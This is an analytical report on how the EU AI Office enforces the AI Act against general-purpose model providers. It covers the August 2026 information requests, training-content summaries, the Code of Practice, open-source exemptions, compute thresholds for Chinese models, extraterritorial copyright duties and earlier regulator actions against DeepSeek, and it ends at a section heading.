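The Commission could still make a case for withholding the full list. Companies might cooperate less if they expected publicity from the start, and readers might take a company's presence on the list as an accusation. If the list showed which companies received the extra safety questions, it could also reveal which ones the AI Office believes have a model with systemic risk. Some of those companies may not have disclosed how much compute they used, or may dispute the classification.

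The Commission has been more open under the Digital Services Act. In January 2024 it announced information requests under that law and named every recipient, according to Reuters' *EU sends information request to 17 tech firms including Amazon, Apple, Meta* (2024). The headline counts services such as Google Maps and YouTube separately, and the 17 belonged to 11 corporate groups. They included AliExpress and TikTok, so Chinese ownership did not stop the Commission from naming a recipient. The Digital Services Act also has a professional secrecy rule, which evidently did not prevent the announcement.

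The comparison is limited because the Commission had already publicly classed all 17 services as very large platforms or search engines, so the announcement revealed only that they had received a letter. Under the AI Act, companies initially decide for themselves whether they are providers of general-purpose models, so naming a little-known company could reveal that the AI Office considers it one.

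The Commission does not treat every recipient's identity as secret, since its officials have named OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had announced their incidents in July, so confirming that the Commission had questions revealed little. Virkkunen identified the Chinese firms only by nationality. So far, the Commission seems to give a rough number, regions and subjects for the whole group, and to name a company only when it is already publicly connected with the matter.

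Article 78 restricts what authorities do with companies' information but does not stop a company from announcing that it has received a letter. Mätzler wrote about the requests without naming any of his clients.

Journalists, authors and others in the EU can also ask the Commission for the list under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on access to documents. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would undermine an investigation or a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. An author could argue that there is such an interest in knowing which developers have been asked about copyright, but the Commission would probably answer that she can already check which of them have published a training-content summary.

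## How the recipients were chosen

When Virkkunen disclosed the requests in August, she said the safety request did not go to every provider, because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them in recent months, according to Euractiv. On copyright, she said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training-content summary or had not answered informal questions about how they comply with copyright law.

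Neither reason refers to the summer's hacking incidents, although headlines often linked them to the requests, as in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The incidents did come before the requests and may well have influenced what the AI Office asked, but a company did not need to have had an incident to receive a request. More than 30 companies received requests, while the best-known incidents involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

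The Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web describes the copyright criterion slightly differently. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission described two parallel tracks at its midday briefing on 1 September, and that the copyright track was aimed especially at companies that had neither joined the voluntary dialogues nor published summaries. According to Euractiv, either failing was enough, so a company that published a summary but ignored an informal question could still have received a letter. Euractiv's version is safer to rely on because Euractiv interviewed Virkkunen.

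Outsiders can check whether a company has published a summary, but dialogues and unanswered emails leave no public record. The closest public sign that a company cooperates with the AI Office is its signature on the Code of Practice.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

About 26 companies signed the Code at the start, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews in August 2025. The official list has changed since. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories:

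- **American:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER
- **European and other:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo and Pleias

In April the European Commission listed 28 companies. Eight later disappeared from the list and one was added. All eight were little-known firms, such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and some may never have provided a general-purpose model.

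Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. No Chinese developer appears on either version of the list.

At least nine recipients of the August letters had probably signed nothing. The letters went to "more than 30" companies, which means at least 31, and there were only 22 signatories, counting xAI. The Commission warns that new signatories can take a while to appear on its page, but nine would be a lot of names to be missing for that reason.

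The Code is easy to confuse with a second one from 2026, on labelling AI-generated content. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) reports that about 190 signatories, including Meta, joined the labelling code, but that Chinese developers of large models did not join that one either. The only Chinese signatory it names is Lenovo, which is better known for computers. The labelling code has no bearing on Meta's duties as a provider of models.

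Signing the Code is a reasonable but imperfect sign that a company is in dialogue with the AI Office. The AI Office chairs the signatories' taskforce, which gives them a regular channel to officials. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code.

If signatories were the companies in close dialogue, the August safety questions would have gone mainly to Meta and to Chinese developers with very large models. This inference is weak because a company can talk to the AI Office without signing anything, and a signatory can be slow to reply. It also fits poorly with the account by Mätzler, who mentions no exception for signatories.

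### What surveys of training-content summaries found

Maynard, who compiles a dataset of the summaries, points out that there is no official register of them. Each company publishes wherever it likes, so a survey can only report what its researchers found.

At the end of 2025, the large developers had published very little about their training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) looked at three model families released after the duty to publish a training data summary began: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series. Each came with roughly a paragraph about its training data, far short of what the Commission's template requires. All three companies had signed the Code, which committed them to publishing the summary.

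Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz then made the first systematic search for public summaries of training content, described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). By 12 January 2026 they had found five. The ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* reports that these came from four providers, all with small or open-source models. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has continued the search since.

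| Date of search | Summaries found | Providers that had published | Models judged to lack a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | 4 | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | Not stated | 20 |
| 21 August 2026 | 44 | 20 | Not stated |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 28 | 46 |

The figures for 7 August come from the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), those for 21 August from its *Discovered Public Summaries*, and those for December from its *GPAI Training Transparency*. The last two provider counts are the number of different names on the lab's lists.

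None of these searches started from a fixed list of providers, so they don't give the share of companies that complied. The closest available figure is for models. On 7 August the lab had found 39 summaries and thought another 20 were due, so about two-thirds were in place. This slightly overstates compliance, because some of the 39 covered older models whose summaries were not due until 2027.

Most large American developers published summaries before the AI Office sent its first letters. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI each had at least one on the lab's list of 21 August, three days earlier. The approach of enforcement seems to have been enough to make them publish.

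Eight more providers appeared on the list between then and December: Aleph Alpha, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Midjourney, NVIDIA, OpenLLM France, Pleias and Tencent. We would expect additions like these if letters had prompted some companies to publish, but they are weak evidence about any one company. A company may have published because it was launching a new model or had read about the requests in the news, or the lab may have overlooked a document that already existed. The lab found some summaries only by chance, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, not with its model documentation.

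#### How full the summaries are

The Commission's template has three parts: basic facts about the provider and the model, a list of data sources, and an account of how the provider handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content. Blankvoort and colleagues turned the template into 242 checks, such as whether the information is complete and easy to access. The results feed into one grade for transparency (how clear and complete the information is) and another for usefulness (whether someone such as an author could act on it).

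Small developers did best at first. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported that, of the first five summaries, only Microsoft's, for its Phi model, had failed. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss open model, got straight A's.

The larger companies' summaries lowered the average. In August the grades were mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Most providers stated that they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the edition, so nobody can tell which pages were in it. None listed the websites it had crawled itself, although the template asks for them. Some, including Mistral, left out the names of their crawlers, which website owners need to block them.

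The vagueness comes partly from the template, in which providers report the amount of training text by choosing one of three bands, the top one with no upper limit. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was in the same band as an open model with only three billion parameters.

By December the lab had also graded summaries from four Chinese companies. DeepSeek's got a D+ on both counts, while those from Tencent and MiniMax got a C+ and a C. OpenAI's summaries got a C+ and a D+, so the Chinese documents were not obviously worse than the American ones.

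These are the lab's grades, and the AI Office may judge the same documents differently. Virkkunen's criterion, as Euractiv reported it, was whether a company had published the form. If the AI Office applied it literally, publishing even a very poor summary was enough to pass that part of the test.

### A worked example

The table shows how eleven providers from the United States, Europe and China fare on the first half of the copyright criterion, the missing summary. **The last column is inferred from public records and is not a list of recipients.** "Some models" means the company had published at least one summary but seemed to lack one for another recent model.

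| Provider | Model released since August 2025 | Code of Practice | Any summary found by 21 August 2026 | Would meet the copyright criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-5 | Signed | Yes | Some models |
| Google (US) | Gemini 3 | Signed | Yes | Some models |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark | Refused | Yes | No gap found |
| xAI (US) | Grok 4.5 | Safety chapter only | Yes | No gap found |
| IBM (US) | Granite 4.0 H | Signed | No | Yes |
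| Mistral (France) | Mistral Large 3 | Signed | Yes | Some models |
| Almawave (Italy) | Velvet 25B (release date uncertain) | Signed | No | Probably |
| Alibaba (China) | Yes, according to the lab | Not signed | No | Yes, if on the EU market |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4 | Not signed | No | Yes, if on the EU market |
| MiniMax (China) | M3 and H3 | Not signed | Yes, for M3 | Some models |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K2.5 | Not signed | No | Yes, if on the EU market |

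On a strict reading, the criterion covers companies that had published no summary at all. Five of the eleven fit: IBM, Almawave, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Three of these are Chinese, but the other two had signed the Code, which includes a commitment to publish.

A looser reading would cover any company that lacked a summary for any new model, and nine of the eleven fit it. OpenAI, for instance, had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. That may be permissible, because the lab accepts that one summary could cover both if Sol is a version of Luna without significant differences. MiniMax is a mild case, since it launched H3 only on 31 July (Liu, 2026, *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*).

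Meta and xAI are the only two companies in the table with no gap. This is odd, because they are also the only two that didn't fully sign the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only part of it. The result is probably due to how the lab searched. In December it listed 46 models without a summary, all from full signatories, so it seems to have checked the signatories' models first. If so, nobody has checked Meta's and xAI's other models as carefully, and both companies look better in the table than they should.

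The Chinese entries are conditional because the duty to publish a summary applies only to models placed on the EU market. For this reason, Maynard declined to call the lack of a summary for Kimi K2.5 a breach. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the duty also covers open-source models, so an open licence would not excuse a missing summary.

The other half of the criterion could change the result in any row. For example, if Meta had ignored an informal question about copyright, it would have qualified for a letter despite its summaries, and nothing in the public record would show this.

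#### Whether the criterion can account for more than 30 letters

Ten of the 21 full signatories had no summary on the lab's list of 21 August. In its August article, the lab also named seven Chinese companies that had recent models but no summary: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Moonshot, Tencent and Xiaomi. ByteDance, Midjourney and NVIDIA appeared on the list only later. Together, these three groups make 20 candidates on the strict reading.

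A few of the 20 may not belong in that group, because some of the smaller signatories may have released nothing new since August 2025. But the lab has probably missed some developers in countries such as South Korea and Japan. A total somewhat above 30 is therefore plausible even if the AI Office applied the criterion strictly and sent no copyright letters to the five famous companies that Euractiv approached for comment. On the looser reading, most of those five would have received one.

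The same records show that signing the Code is a poor guide to whether a provider has published a summary. Of the 20 providers with a summary on 21 August, 11 had signed the Code in full and nine had not. Maynard had already warned against treating signing as a proxy for publishing, or the reverse, after xAI became the first company in the dataset to publish a summary without signing the whole Code.

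### What a letter implies about a company

A copyright letter most likely means that a company's paperwork was missing or that it didn't answer an email. The letter is not evidence of how dangerous the company's models are. If IBM received one, the obvious reason would be that nobody could find its summary.

A safety letter is a bit more informative, since the AI Office had reason to send those questions only to companies with very capable models. But if the office applied Virkkunen's criterion as she described it, the letters can't be used to rank those companies by risk either. If two developers had equally powerful models, but one met officials every month while the other rarely replied, only the second would get a letter, even though the first may have worse security.

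Not receiving a letter is just as hard to interpret. It could mean that a company was cooperating well, that all its models were old enough to have until 2027 to comply, that it does not offer them in the EU, or that the AI Office had not noticed it yet. A company that received no letter in August should not present this as approval.

No Chinese developer had signed the Code, and the lab could find a summary from only one. An official applying the copyright criterion without regard to nationality would therefore still have written to many Chinese companies, so their inclusion among the recipients is not evidence that the Commission singled them out.

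### Whether to start with the companies that don't respond

The AI Office prefers dialogue, which it uses "to assess compliance and clarify questions to support providers’ efforts", according to the European Commission. It also wants the talks to improve how companies assess and reduce systemic risks. It keeps its formal powers for cases where talks fall short, so a company that does not answer at all is the natural first recipient of a formal request.

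There are good practical arguments for this order. The AI Office would learn more from a formal letter to a company it knows little about than from one to a company with which it has recently discussed the same matters. A missing summary is also one of the easiest breaches to establish, because the Office only has to check whether the document exists. And companies have more reason to cooperate if doing so spares them formal demands.

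Fairness also supports this conclusion. Small teams such as the one behind Apertus filled in the template properly and on time, so it is hard to argue that a company the size of Alibaba could not.

The main objection is that companies in dialogue with the AI Office, including the developers of some of the most capable models, avoid formal questions. It is much less clear that the fines for misleading answers cover what an employee says in an informal meeting than a reply to a formal request. Dialogues also differ from company to company, so the AI Office may get answers it cannot compare.

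The history of the summaries partly supports the objection. OpenAI, Google and Mistral were all signatories and had a channel to the AI Office, yet none of them had published a proper summary by the end of 2025. Open Future suggested at the time that companies were delaying until enforcement began in August 2026. All three had published by that August. The dialogues may have focused on safety and barely covered the summaries, but the timing suggests that the prospect of fines did more to get them published than a year of friendly contact did.

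Blankvoort and colleagues wanted the AI Office to concentrate on blatant failures by the largest companies and to avoid burdening smaller ones that act in good faith. A test based on whether a summary exists could do the reverse, because a start-up that doesn't know about the template would get a letter, while a large company could avoid one by publishing a vague summary.

OpenAI and Anthropic were in dialogue with the AI Office, but both soon received the formal requests about their incidents that Euronews reported in October. So the AI Office is willing to move from talks to formal questions, at least when the problem is already in the news. A company with a less visible problem might be able to stay in talks for much longer.

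The criterion makes more sense for copyright than for safety. Anyone can see which companies haven't published a summary, and questioning those companies first is a sensible way to start when there are many providers. The Commission says only a small number of providers have models with systemic risk, so sending all of them the same formal safety questions would take the AI Office little work. The answers would be comparable, and providers could be penalized for misleading ones. If Mätzler's account is true of companies other than his clients, the August letters may have been closer to that approach than Virkkunen suggested.

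## What the Act's text says about providers outside the EU

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether they are established in the EU or elsewhere (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*, including the 2026 amendments). The AI Office can therefore write to a company in California or Hangzhou that offers its model in the EU.

Article 2 applies the Act to a foreign company that provides or uses an AI system if someone uses the system's output in the EU, even if the company never offered the system there. The article has no such rule for models, so a model's developer is covered only if the model itself has reached the EU market in some way. If a consultancy in New York uses an American model to write a report for a client in Madrid, the report alone doesn't make the model's developer answerable to the AI Office.

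### What counts as placing a model on the market

Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU, in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company does this if, for example:

- it offers the model through an API or a cloud service;
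- it uploads the model to a public repository for download in the EU;
- it builds the model into a chatbot on the web, or into a mobile app, that people in the EU can use;
- it copies the model onto a customer's own servers;
- it uses the model internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU.

The company that uploads a model is its provider, even if another company runs the repository. A Chinese laboratory with no office, customers or revenue in Europe can therefore become a provider by uploading a model's weights to an American download site.

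There is little doubt that the Act applies to the big American developers, because they sell subscriptions and API access in the EU. A developer that only gives its weights away has slightly more room to argue that it doesn't apply, since the supply has to be part of a commercial activity. A university group might argue that its release was not commercial, but this would be much harder for a company that releases free weights to attract customers to its paid API.

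The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission says it will base its enforcement on them, so a foreign company that reads the Act more narrowly should expect to defend its reading in court.

#### Models inside other companies' products

A model can also reach the EU inside another company's product. Suppose a developer in Shenzhen licenses its model to a German manufacturer, which builds it into a home assistant. The developer is the model's provider because it has supplied the model to a company in the EU. The manufacturer may be the provider of the assistant, an AI system with separate rules.

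Suppose the manufacturer is in Vietnam and exports the assistant to the EU. The Chinese developer has dealt with nobody in Europe, but the European Commission would still treat it as the model's provider once the assistant goes on sale there. The developer can avoid this only if it has excluded the distribution and use of its model in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case the manufacturer becomes the model's provider.

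Without this rule, a model could be in use across the EU with nobody responsible for it. But the manufacturer would have to publish a summary of training data it has probably never seen, and the developer would have no duty under the Act to help.

#### Whether a licence can keep a model out of the EU

A company that sells access to its model can stay out of the EU by refusing customers there. This is harder when the model can be downloaded publicly. Tencent, for example, released its Hunyuan-Large model in 2024 under a licence that does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, but the licence doesn't prevent people in those places from downloading the model.

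The guidelines don't settle whether such a clause is enough. It may be, because the developer has given no permission for use in the EU, and the guidelines accept a clear exclusion when another company builds the model into a product. But they also list a public upload as a way of placing a model on the market, and a file that anyone in the EU can download is available there in practice. A developer that also blocked downloads from EU addresses would have a much stronger case.

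Relying on the licence alone is also risky because a licence that excludes Europeans does not count as free and open-source under the guidelines. If the exclusion failed, the developer would be a provider on the EU market without the open-source exemptions.

### The representative in the EU

Article 54, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market. It must do so by written mandate, and the mandate must allow the representative to:

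- check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties under Article 53 and, for models with systemic risk, Article 55;
- keep a copy of the documentation available to the authorities for 10 years after the model reaches the market;
- give the AI Office the information it needs to verify compliance, if it makes a reasoned request;
- cooperate with the authorities in any action they take over the model.

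The AI Office can address the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it. For example, it can send a letter meant for a company in Hangzhou to the company's representative in Dublin, which must have the technical documentation available. The AI Office then doesn't have to work out which department of a foreign company deals with European regulators.

The representative must also end the mandate if it has reason to think that the provider is breaching its duties, and must immediately tell the AI Office why. This gives the representative some leverage over its client, but Article 54 provides no grace period. Taken literally, it requires a representative that notices a missing training-content summary to resign, even if the client has promised to publish one the following week. The AI Office would learn of the breach but lose its contact in the EU. In practice, a representative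 is likely to press its client to fix the problem first.

Providers of open-source models don't need a representative in the EU unless the model has systemic risk. The AI Office can still request information from a provider without one, but may have to send the request abroad.

### What open-weight developers still owe

The AI Act broadly exempts open-source AI systems in Article 2. Its exception for open-source models, in Article 53, is much narrower.

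| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Training-content summary | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised representative, if the provider is outside the EU | No | Yes |
| Safety and security duties under Article 55 | No | Yes |

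The European Commission justifies keeping the two copyright-related duties by saying that an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law. Anyone can download the weights and test what the model does, but they can't tell from the weights which websites the developer copied.

To qualify for the Act's open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The licence may require credit to the original developer and include proportionate safety restrictions. But it may not limit the model to research or non-commercial use, or require large companies to get a separate licence. Meta's Llama licences don't meet this last condition, because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly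 users to ask Meta for a separate licence.

The developer also can't make money from access to the model. It can sell optional services alongside a free download, so a company that publishes its weights and runs a paid API can still qualify. A company doesn't qualify if it offers the model only on its own website and shows advertisements there. Under the guidelines, requiring users' personal data also counts as payment, unless the data is used only to keep the model secure.

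The copyright questions in the August letters could therefore apply to companies that don't have to keep a technical file. If a Chinese developer publishes a fairly small model under a genuinely open licence, the AI Office can't fault it for having no file or representative, but it can still ask how the developer handles copyright opt-outs and why it hasn't published a summary.

The AI Office can also ask for information that the file would normally contain, such as how much compute the developer used, because the exception depends on that information. So a developer that doesn't have to keep a file may still have to work out these figures if the office asks.

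### How close Chinese models come to the systemic-risk threshold

For a Chinese open-weight developer, a great deal depends on whether its model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations of training compute. A rough estimate takes two numbers. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

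That is about a third of the threshold. To reach it, DeepSeek would have had to train the same model on about 45 trillion tokens.

The 37 billion figure includes only the model's active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion in total, but it is a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only a small part of the network. The formula in the guidelines uses the total because it is meant for dense models, which use all their parameters every time. Using the total for DeepSeek-V3 would give about 6 × 10^25 operations, six times the threshold. The active number is the right one here because the Act's threshold is based on the operations actually performed.

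The table applies the same estimate to two Chinese models from 2026, using the sizes their developers have stated. Moonshot AI built Kimi K2.5 by training its earlier Kimi K2 on roughly as much data again, so its token count includes both rounds of training.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
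| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 32 billion | About 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | More than 32 trillion | More than 9.4 × 10^24 | At least 94% |

DeepSeek V4-Pro may well exceed the threshold. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. The European Commission also counts later fine-tuning and the compute used to generate training data that the developer doesn't publish, including data it discards. It excludes evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a separate model from which the new one learns. V4-Pro would exceed the threshold if the later stages added 6 or 7% to the pre-training compute. Kimi K2.5 would need about 70% more, which seems much less likely.

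Other Chinese developers are harder to assess. Alibaba said it trained Qwen3-Max, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, but did not say how many parameters the model uses per token. With that much training text, it crosses the threshold if the number is above about 46 billion.

None of this is precise enough to classify a model close to the threshold. Providers may choose their own method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%, and 94% of the threshold is well inside that margin, so DeepSeek could in good faith arrive at a figure on either side. If the figure is above the threshold, DeepSeek must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. If it is below, the Commission can still designate the model because of its capabilities or impact.

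This small difference matters a lot because above the threshold DeepSeek would lose every open-source exemption and also have to meet the safety and security duties. That is a good reason for the AI Office to ask open-weight developers about compute before most other things.

#### When a new version is still an old model

The guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, so it could argue that K2.5 is a later stage of the same model and that K2.5's missing training-content summary is not yet overdue.

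The AI Office could reply that a second round of training as long as the first is a new large pre-training run, and therefore produces a new model. This seems the better reading, since otherwise a developer could keep extending an old model and retain the later deadline. But the guidelines don't specify how much extra training makes a new model, so Moonshot could reasonably argue its position in an answer to the AI Office.

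If another company does the extra training, however, the Commission considers that company a provider only if it uses more than about a third of the original model's training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, a third is 1.1 × 10^24 operations, far more than most companies use to adapt a model. European businesses that fine-tune Chinese models will therefore rarely become providers, and the AI Office will have to send its questions to the original developers in China.

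### Whether EU copyright standards apply to training abroad

Suppose a French newspaper puts a machine-readable notice on its website forbidding anyone to mine it for AI training. An American developer copies the articles anyway, onto servers in Virginia, and later offers the finished model in France. If the copying had taken place in the EU, the newspaper's opt-out would have prevented the developer from relying on the general exception for text and data mining. But because it took place in Virginia, American law governs its legality and has no equivalent opt-out.

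Article 53 requires the developer to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs, but does not mention where the training took place. *Recital 106*, part of the Act's preamble as published by the European Commission, states that every provider on the EU market should comply with this duty regardless of the jurisdiction where the copying for training happened, so that nobody gains an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere.

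Quintais (2025) explains the recital as a product safety approach in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, a policy brief for a think tank that received support for the project from Meta and Google. A model offered in the EU has to meet EU requirements, just as an imported toy does. He also explains why this approach is hard to reconcile with copyright, which is territorial. Each country's law governs the copying that takes place there, and countries generally can't regulate conduct outside their borders.

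#### The case for applying the recital

The strongest argument for the recital is that it sets a condition for selling in the EU. The American developer can go on training in Virginia under American law, and has to respect the newspaper's opt-out only if it also wants to sell the model in France. The EU has set conditions on foreign production before. In 2024, for example, it adopted a ban on products made with forced labour anywhere in the world.

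Without the recital, developers could also easily avoid the duty by training in the country with the most permissive rules and then selling the model in the EU. The burden would fall mainly on companies that train in Europe, such as Mistral, which would be a strange result for an EU law.

#### The case against it

Opponents can argue from the wording of Article 53, which requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law. That law doesn't govern copying in the United States. On this view, a developer that trains only there could satisfy the article with a policy that doesn't cover opt-outs during training, because EU copyright rules don't apply at that stage. A recital can help interpret an article, but it can't create a duty that the article doesn't contain.

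The comparison with product safety also has limits. A dangerous toy can hurt a child in France, so France has a clear interest in how it was made. A model trained on articles whose publishers opted out is no more dangerous to its users than one trained without them. If the copying harmed the newspaper, that harm arguably took place in the United States, where the law may allow such copying. The EU would in effect be asking American and Chinese companies to follow its copyright policy when they train models at home.

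This view has some support in the European Parliament, although its members want the opposite outcome. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) quotes a parliamentary report that says territoriality "must be adapted" so that EU law covers training abroad, and that calls for keeping non-compliant models off the EU market. Such a change would hardly be necessary if recital 106 had already settled the matter. The report has no legal force, and it is unclear whether such a ban would be compatible with the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property.

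#### What the courts have decided

The dispute is still open. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), from October, lists it among the unsettled questions about Article 53. The main European cases so far have dealt with other parts of the problem:

- **GEMA v OpenAI.** In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German society that manages music rights. It held that song lyrics which OpenAI's models had memorised and reproduced were infringing copies.
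- **Getty Images v Stability AI.** The same month, the High Court in London ruled on a claim by the photo agency Getty against the maker of an image generator. Getty had dropped its complaint about training during the trial, because it lacked evidence that any training took place in the United Kingdom.
- **Like Company v Google.** A Hungarian publisher sued Google over the alleged use of its content, including to train the Gemini model, and the case went to the EU's Court of Justice, which Chambers' *Hengeler Mueller represents Google in landmark AI copyright case before CJEU* reports held a hearing on 10 March 2026. On 3 November an Advocate General, who advises the court, found that a chatbot's real-time reuse of press articles may infringe publishers' rights, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. The opinion does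 not bind the judges.

The British case, though not an EU case, shows most clearly why recital 106 matters. Getty ran into the ordinary territorial limit of copyright, under which a claim about training requires the training to have happened in the country whose law is invoked. The Munich case shows a way around this, since a rightsholder can sue over what a model contains or produces in Europe. That helps a songwriter whose lyrics a chatbot repeats word for word, but it does much less for the French newspaper if the model has learned from its articles and never reproduces them.

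The Court of Justice could say more about training when it decides the Like Company case, but it could also answer the Hungarian court's questions without deciding what the AI Act requires of a model trained abroad. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, urge the judges to be cautious.

#### What this means for a company that receives questions

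The Commission probably has the better argument on the narrow point. Article 53 doesn't say where its copyright duty applies, and courts often use recitals to fill that kind of gap. The duty also falls on a company that has chosen to enter the EU market. But the American developer would face consequences for its training in Virginia only under the AI Act. The Commission could fine it, ask it to bring its policy into line, or ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. None of this would turn lawful copying in Virginia into copyright infringement, and the newspaper could not use the Act to claim damages for the training. Quintais points out that the Act and copyright law operate independently, so a breach of one is not automatically a breach of the other.

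The legal basis for applying the AI Act to providers outside the EU is stronger for the training-content summary than for the copyright policy. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* (2024) notes that the recital refers expressly only to the copyright policy. But the summary requirement hardly depends on the recital, because a developer only has to describe the data behind a model it offers in the EU, not train differently in another country.

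The territoriality dispute therefore doesn't excuse a foreign company from answering the AI Office's copyright questions. The office may ask how the company treated opt-outs because it needs the answer to assess the company's copyright policy. The company can truthfully say that it trained in the United States, did not follow European opt-outs there, and believes the Act does not require it to. It would risk a dispute over the policy, but not a fine for a misleading answer.

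## How earlier EU demands on foreign companies turned out

A foreign provider may decide not to answer the AI Office even when it is required to. European authorities have for years sent demands to American and Chinese technology companies under laws on privacy, online platforms and foreign subsidies, with widely varying results. One company ignored several national regulators and paid them nothing. Another suspended a product feature across the EU about a week after it received a request.

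### DeepSeek in Italy

On 28 January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, sent DeepSeek an information request under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) lists the questions: which personal data the chatbot collected and why, the legal basis for using the data, whether the data was stored on servers in China, and whether the company scraped personal data from the web for training. The Garante gave DeepSeek 20 days to reply, according to Lewis Silkin (2025).

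DeepSeek replied in two days. It said that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante found that the app was gone from the stores, but that the website still worked in Italy and existing users still had access. In its statement of 30 January 2025, *Intelligenza artificiale*, the Garante called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory". It barred DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. The order was still in force a year later.

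DeepSeek's main argument would also fail under the AI Act, because the Commission's guidelines count making a chatbot available on the web to people in the EU as placing a model on the market. According to datenschutz notizen, the Garante also found that DeepSeek had breached the GDPR's duty to cooperate because its reply did not give details of what it did with personal data.

The two-day turnaround is a poor guide to what the AI Office will do. The Garante used an urgent power to restrict data processing, whereas the AI Office can order interim measures only if it sees a risk of serious damage and a likely infringement. A missing training-content summary would be unlikely to meet those conditions.

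DeepSeek's later conduct was more mixed than its first reply suggests, and it was apparently willing to make changes that took little effort. By mid-February it had added a section for European users to its privacy policy. On 21 May the Greek authority ordered it to appoint an EU representative, which the GDPR also requires, and it did so within a week. But when the Berlin authority asked it to remove its apps from German stores, stop sending data to China, or bring the transfers into line with the GDPR, it did not comply.

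DeepSeek chose Prighter, Andreas Mätzler's firm, as its representative under privacy law. This doesn't show that DeepSeek also uses Prighter for the AI Act, but if it does, Mätzler's account of the August letters may draw on one sent to DeepSeek.

South Korea's privacy regulator got much further. It wrote to DeepSeek at the end of January 2025, and the company admitted that it had not taken Korean law into account. DeepSeek suspended new downloads on 15 February, appointed a local representative, let users opt out of having their prompts used for training, and returned to the app stores on 28 April. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement, stricter rules on local representatives, and possibly the value of the Korean market to DeepSeek. They add that DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees and was hearing from a dozen regulators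 at once, so overload may explain some of its silence in Europe.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

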